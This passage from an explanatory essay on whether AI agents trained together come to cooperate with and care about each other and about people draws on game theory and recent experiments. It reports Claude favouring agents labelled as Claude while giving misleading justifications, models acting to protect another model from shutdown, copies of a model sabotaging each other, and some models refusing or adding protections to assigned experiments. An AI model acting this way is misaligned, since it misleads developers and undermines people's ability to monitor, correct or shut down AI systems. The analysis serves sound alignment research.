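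Claude Opus 4.8 showed such concern 38% of the time, and the other four models did so between 27% and 32% of the time. The ranking changed a lot from one setting to the next. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted a subagent and came second to last overall, but it was the most willing to give up its own places in the queue.

Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. The gap was as large as 13 percentage points, averaged over the settings. To find out what caused Claude's favouritism, Cassel and colleagues switched the labels identifying the other model to Claude. The table shows how often Claude shared resources in a purchasing task.

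| The other agent really is | Its label | Claude shares |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 51% |
| Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | 15% |

Only the label had a significant effect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models prefer whatever identity a researcher has assigned them, and that this preference biases their judgements of job candidates and security software. Such a label is a green beard, so outsiders could exploit it by copying it.

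Claude's explanations mostly didn't reveal the bias. In 76% of sessions, it justified sharing with agents labelled as Claude by calling it the efficient choice. With other labels, it justified keeping the resources in 87% of sessions by saying it needed to focus on its own task. A developer who read only these explanations would probably miss the favouritism.

Concern for other models could also weaken human control over them. Monitoring, modifying and shutting down a model are standard safety measures, but an agent might see them as harmful to that model and try to prevent them. Cassel and colleagues cite an experiment in which all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown. But when they themselves asked models to build experiments that might distress other models, some added protections or refused, and none secretly sabotaged the work. The models also almost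 never refused the experiments that Cassel and colleagues considered most useful for safety.

None of the recipients in the seven settings was a person, so the study can't show whether models prefer each other to people. In an earlier experiment that Cassel and colleagues cite, most language-model agents sent less money to AI partners than to humans. Models therefore don't necessarily treat other AI systems as insiders and people as outsiders.

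Developers may also be able to change where a model draws the line between partners it cooperates with and those it doesn't. They could hide or shuffle labels during training so that a partner's label doesn't predict its behaviour. This would remove one cue, but if a model's own kind did cooperate more reliably, training would still reward the model for finding another way to recognise them. Including cooperative partners of many kinds, among them people, would address that incentive more directly.

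### Are copies of one model like close relatives?

Whether training favours generosity between copies of a model depends on how developers set up the training. This is so even though copies have identical parameters and so, by Hamilton's rule, might seem to have even more reason than siblings to help each other.

Suppose one copy of a model gives up 5 points of reward so that another copy gains 15. If training credits each action only with the reward of the copy that took it, the generous action counts as a loss of 5 and becomes less likely, even though both copies use the same parameters. Piche and colleagues' models learned to defect against themselves in this way. If training credits the action with both copies' rewards, the action counts as a gain of 10 and becomes more likely. As with Metta AI's kinship scores, the share of the partner's reward that counts plays the role of relatedness,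 and identical parameters don't determine that share.

Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages supports this. The agents in each run were copies of one model, but they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Since all the runs involved copies, shared parameters can't explain why some ended in a truce and others didn't.

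Copies of an AI system tend to make the same choices, which is different from caring about each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their part of a shared project. When agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Very similar agents could therefore cooperate well for a long time and then all stop together.

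Developers can choose how much a person's gains and losses count in training, so it matters less that people share no parameters with a model. But those gains and losses are hard to measure. A developer who uses people's approval as the measure is again rewarding whatever looks good to people.

### Partners with little to offer

Hendrycks argued that reciprocity would stop protecting people once they had too little to offer. The condition for repeated play, w > c/b, shows how quickly that could happen. Suppose helping costs a strong player 5, and a weak player that plays tit for tat has less and less to give in return:

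| Value of the weak player's help, b | Chance of another round needed | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 2 |
| 6 | 83% | 6 |
| 5.5 | 91% | 11 |
| 5.05 | 99% | 101 |
| 4 | Impossible | |

The number of rounds the pair must expect to play rises slowly at first, by only half a round as the value of the weak player's help falls from 15 to 10. Near 5, a small further drop raises it to a hundred. How much the weak player gains makes no difference. If the weak player could return only 4, reciprocity would fail even if the strong player's help were worth 1,000 to the weak player.

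Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment models exploited unconditional cooperators. People who depended on an AI system and could not withhold anything from it would be in much the same position as those cooperators.

One reply is that c may shrink along with b. If helping a person costs a very capable system only 0.01, a person who can return 0.02 is still worth cooperating with, provided there is more than an even chance of another round. The cost could be this low for answering questions or giving medical advice. It is less likely to be low for land and electricity, because leaving those to people means giving up whatever the system could have done with them, and that loss grows as the system becomes more capable.

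Third parties can also reward a strong player for treating the weak well, as in ozb's proposal, if they are powerful enough and care how people fare.

The most robust reply is to train systems to care about people directly, since they would then help without needing repayment. Suppose a system counts each unit a person gains as a fraction of a unit for itself. If it must give up 5 units to provide a person with 1,000, it will help as long as that fraction is above 0.5%. Very slight concern is therefore enough when helping takes little from the giver and is valuable to the recipient, but it wouldn't make the system give up something it wanted nearly as much as people did.

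There is some evidence that training can produce concern for those who can't return it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on artificial documents that expressed concern for animals. A control model got the same training with documents about urban density instead. After both had learned to follow instructions, the first model scored 55.7% on a test of how models respond to questions about harm to animals, and the control scored 44.8%. The first model also showed more compassion towards people on a separate test, although its documents were about animals. However, both tests measure what a model writes, and a model gives up nothing by writing something kind.

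Cassel and colleagues found that Claude was less likely to help other agents when helping meant giving up more. When it monitored conversations between agents, it always stepped in to stop abuse if this left fewer than three other conversations unchecked, but it did so less often as that number rose towards 200. Claude mostly kept working on its own task when another agent showed little or moderate distress, but nearly always helped when the distress was severe. The distressed agents had little to offer in return, so this looks more like concern than reciprocity, though Cassel and colleagues warn that it could be a habit learned from human writing.

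Claude also showed more concern for larger models. When users asked it to run potentially distressing experiments on 66 different models, its concern correlated closely with their number of parameters. The models' capabilities didn't help predict its concern once size was taken into account, and in some cases Claude explained that a small model was unlikely to be able to suffer. If concern depends on the capacity to suffer, people have a strong claim to it however weak they are, so Claude's greater concern for larger models doesn't necessarily mean that a very large system would have little regard for people.

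### When only one side can get hurt

Players in the Hawk-Dove game hold back because they risk injury, so a side that would lose almost nothing from an injury has no reason to hold back. Suppose the prize is worth 2 to each side and both are equally likely to win a fight. An injury lowers the weak side's payoff by 10, as before, but the strong side's by only 0.1. Each cell shows the strong side's payoff, then the weak side's.

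| | Weak side fights | Weak side yields |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side fights | 0.95, −4 | 2, 0 |
| Strong side yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The strong side does better by fighting, no matter what the weak side does, so the weak side does best to yield. The strong side then takes everything without a fight, so the absence of violence doesn't show that the two are getting along well.

The ownership convention doesn't protect the weak side here, because it works only when the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the prize. If the strong side is also more likely to win, the harm has to be far greater. Suppose the prize is worth 2, an injury does harm C, and the strong side wins 95% of fights. It then expects 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × C from a fight, so C has to exceed 38 to deter it.

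An AI system with many copies might lose very little when people shut one of them down. People have more leverage over the system as a whole, because they can cut off its computing power, stop using it or decide not to base a successor on it. This is a good reason to think that AI systems have something to lose today. If AI systems came to run the data centres and the companies, people would find it much harder to carry out those threats.

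### Is human kindness an accident?

Proponents of training models in communities hope that a model trained among others, and that does better by treating them well, will come to care about them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues against this in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He thinks there are many ways to get the benefits that kindness brought our ancestors without being kind. The experiments with language models support his argument. In *CoopEval*, contracts and repeated play made models cooperate, but most of the models' explanations referred to their own payoff.

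Soares also thinks human kindness depends on details of how our minds work. People may understand others partly by using the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. This shortcut is efficient when everyone has a similar mind, and it could be part of why another person's pain bothers us. An AI system that had to predict people, who are very different from it, might use separate machinery, and could then know how much something would hurt a person without being bothered by it.

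Even if an AI system became kind, it might not stay that way. Soares expects a capable system to notice conflicts among its goals and try to resolve them. If kindness had developed because it helped the system get along with others, the system might replace it with something that worked just as well but didn't value others' welfare for its own sake.

Several commenters on *Niceness is unnatural* accept much of this argument but think developers could copy the mechanism behind human kindness without repeating its evolutionary history. One, who studies the innate drives behind human social instincts, suggests working out how those drives operate and adapting them for AI. Another argues that evolution matters only because of the minds it produced, so once researchers understand how those minds work, they can build something similar without needing slow neurons or a shortage of calories.

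This argument supports the view that kind AI is possible, but not the plan to produce it by selection. Both commenters think it would be a mistake to recreate the evolutionary pressures and hope for the same result. Their alternative also depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. The first commenter warns that human drives may work only in a human body, or in a child who grows up at human speed in a human family.

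The second commenter replies that kindness could last, because an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would avoid any change it expected to destroy that value. The risky period comes earlier, when an agent has begun to act kindly but does not yet see kindness as worth keeping.

### Starting with people and their culture

Developers could also put people in the training community, so that agents learn how to treat people by dealing with them. The main obstacle is the amount of people's time it would take. If training took ten million games and each needed ten minutes of a person's time, that would be 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 people. Developers would be tempted to use models that imitate people instead, and agents might learn to tell these models from real people. The community would also need people who are easy to fool, who can't repay a favour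 or who never find out what an agent did. If all the human partners were alert testers with power over the agents' scores, agents could do well just by being careful around testers.

Cooperation is easier to select for when AI systems start with human culture. Animals evolved it without any instruction, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about promises, fairness and compassion when selection begins. Anthropic argues that models have information about human norms but not necessarily the disposition to act on them. It calls for training environments with "the kinds of social pressure that evolution exerted on us". Soares would presumably expect agents to adapt to that pressure without becoming kind. Both could be right, since agents can learn to make truces and keep agreements without caring about anyone.

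Later training can also undo what a model learned from human culture, as it did when Piche and colleagues rewarded models only for their own payoff. The extra compassion towards people that Brazilek and Tidmarsh found did survive further training in following instructions, but that is a milder test than a game in which compassion lowers a model's score. Starting with human culture is therefore more promising if later selection doesn't penalise models for acting on what they learned from it.

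The dangers Softmax acknowledges, cancer-like agents and better-hidden defection, are failures within the group. The immune system Shear has suggested might catch them, but it wouldn't protect people whom the agents had never come to see as part of the group. The cells of a healthy body cooperate almost perfectly, and the body still eats other animals. So the hardest step in Softmax's plan may be the last, when groups of agents that have already learned to act as one have to include people who weren't there when the groups formed.
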